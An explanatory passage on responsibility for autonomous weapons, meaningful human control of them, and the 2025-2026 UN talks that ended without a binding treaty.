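Sparrow considered three candidates for responsibility when an autonomous weapon does wrong: its programmers, the officer who sent it into battle, and the machine itself. If the machine can learn and choose for itself, its programmers may be unable to predict what it will do, and they may have warned the army about this. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the officer for the machine's choice if the officer could not have controlled or foreseen it. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Since nobody can fairly be held responsible, he concluded that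 armies should not use such weapons. He compared them to child soldiers, who can act independently enough to escape their commander's control but not enough to take the blame.

Commanders already answer for weapons that may go astray, such as artillery shells. An officer who knows that a weapon is unpredictable and still uses it near a village is to blame for that choice, whatever the weapon then does. Sparrow accepted this for ordinary weapons, and thought it failed only if a machine were autonomous enough to count as making its own decisions. His argument therefore applies less well to the weapons of 2012 than to more advanced ones. Patriot followed criteria that people had written, and under the British principles for robotics, people would also have been responsible.

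It was hard to hold anyone responsible for the deaths of 2003. Central Command cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He put more of the blame on decisions that software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Each had contributed a little, but none had decided to shoot at a friendly aircraft. Better records could help investigators trace such decisions, but would not make it easier to punish one person for all of them.

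### Meaningful human control

In 2013, Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, proposed that every attack should be under "meaningful human control". The phrase appealed to diplomats because it shifted attention from the machine to the person, but it left a lot undefined. Article 36 began with two examples that would not qualify: a weapon that attacks with no human control, and a person who presses a button whenever a computer signals, without understanding why.

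In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested three conditions for such control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful. The designers must have tested the weapon, and the army must have trained its operators, well enough for them to control it. The operators who fired on the Tornado made a conscious decision, but they were badly informed and inadequately trained.

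Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two other conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge of it. Tracing requires that at least one person who designed or used the system understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for the result. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each shot. The launch at the F/A-18 fails the tracking condition because Patriot fired when the director had a reason to wait.

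Time is the most obvious difficulty. A sailor with five seconds can perhaps stop Phalanx if something is clearly wrong, but can't investigate an ambiguous target. If meaningful control has to happen within those five seconds, nobody has it over Phalanx in automatic mode, and banning that mode might get the ship's crew killed. The alternative is to count earlier decisions as control, such as when to switch the gun on, which kinds of target it may engage, and whether aircraft have a safe route around it.

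Limits of this kind can be effective because they give a weapon fewer chances to make a mistake. If a weapon encounters *n* friendly or civilian objects and mistakes each for a target with probability *p*, it will make *np* wrong attacks on average. In 2003, *n* was about 41,000 flights and *np* was 2. If the flights were equally risky, keeping nine-tenths of them away from Patriot would have reduced *np* to 0.2 without any improvement in the software. The safe return corridors that the Board recommended for aircraft work in this way. Corridors are less useful for protecting people on the ground, who can't be expected to know where a weapon is or keep to a route.

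More time does not guarantee control either. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, 12 times as long as the sailor has, but its display was wrong. People can also approve a computer's suggestions out of habit. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by a program called Lavender in Gaza. The Israeli army disputed the report and said that its analysts check targets independently. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) notes that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it helps people identify targets but does not attack them. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons could therefore leave out a system whose operators had very little control in practice.

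### The UN talks

Countries began discussing these weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

The talks produced non-binding principles in 2019, including one that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. A group of government experts then worked on a more detailed text. At the group's September 2025 meeting, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Two months later, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, urged the group to finish its work. The resolution received 156 votes in favor, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

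On 4 September 2026, the final day of the experts' last meeting, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that objections from the US and Russia might prevent an agreement. Later that day, the group adopted its report by consensus. According to Prompt Media, the report contained elements for a future agreement but did not specify whether that agreement should be legally binding.

That question went to the treaty's five-yearly review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, asked for one year of negotiations on a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. This was narrower than the complete ban demanded in 2012. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed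 negotiations on a binding agreement.

UN talks on autonomous weapons ended without a binding treaty. After arguing through the last night, delegates agreed early on 21 November to spend two more years "elaborating" an agreement by consensus. Experts will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, said the conference had missed an opportunity.

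Accounts differ over who prevented a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, based on reporting by Reuters, says that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report in The Guardian, says that Russia led the opposition and deliberately delayed the talks, while the United States looked for a compromise. It lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also says that European countries supported or were open to a new protocol. They may have preferred a non-binding agreement but been willing to accept a protocol.

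The two sides agree on a fair amount. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and much of the dispute is over whether those laws are enough. The experts' report also gives negotiators a common text. But the new mandate does not change the consensus rule, so Russia or the United States could again block a binding agreement in 2028.

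Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere with only the countries willing to sign, as countries did in 2008 when they banned cluster munitions. In October 2026, 163 countries backed a call for negotiations in the General Assembly's committee, so many would probably sign. The largest military powers might stay out, as the United States and Russia have stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, activists say that armed drones that can choose and strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet in large numbers.
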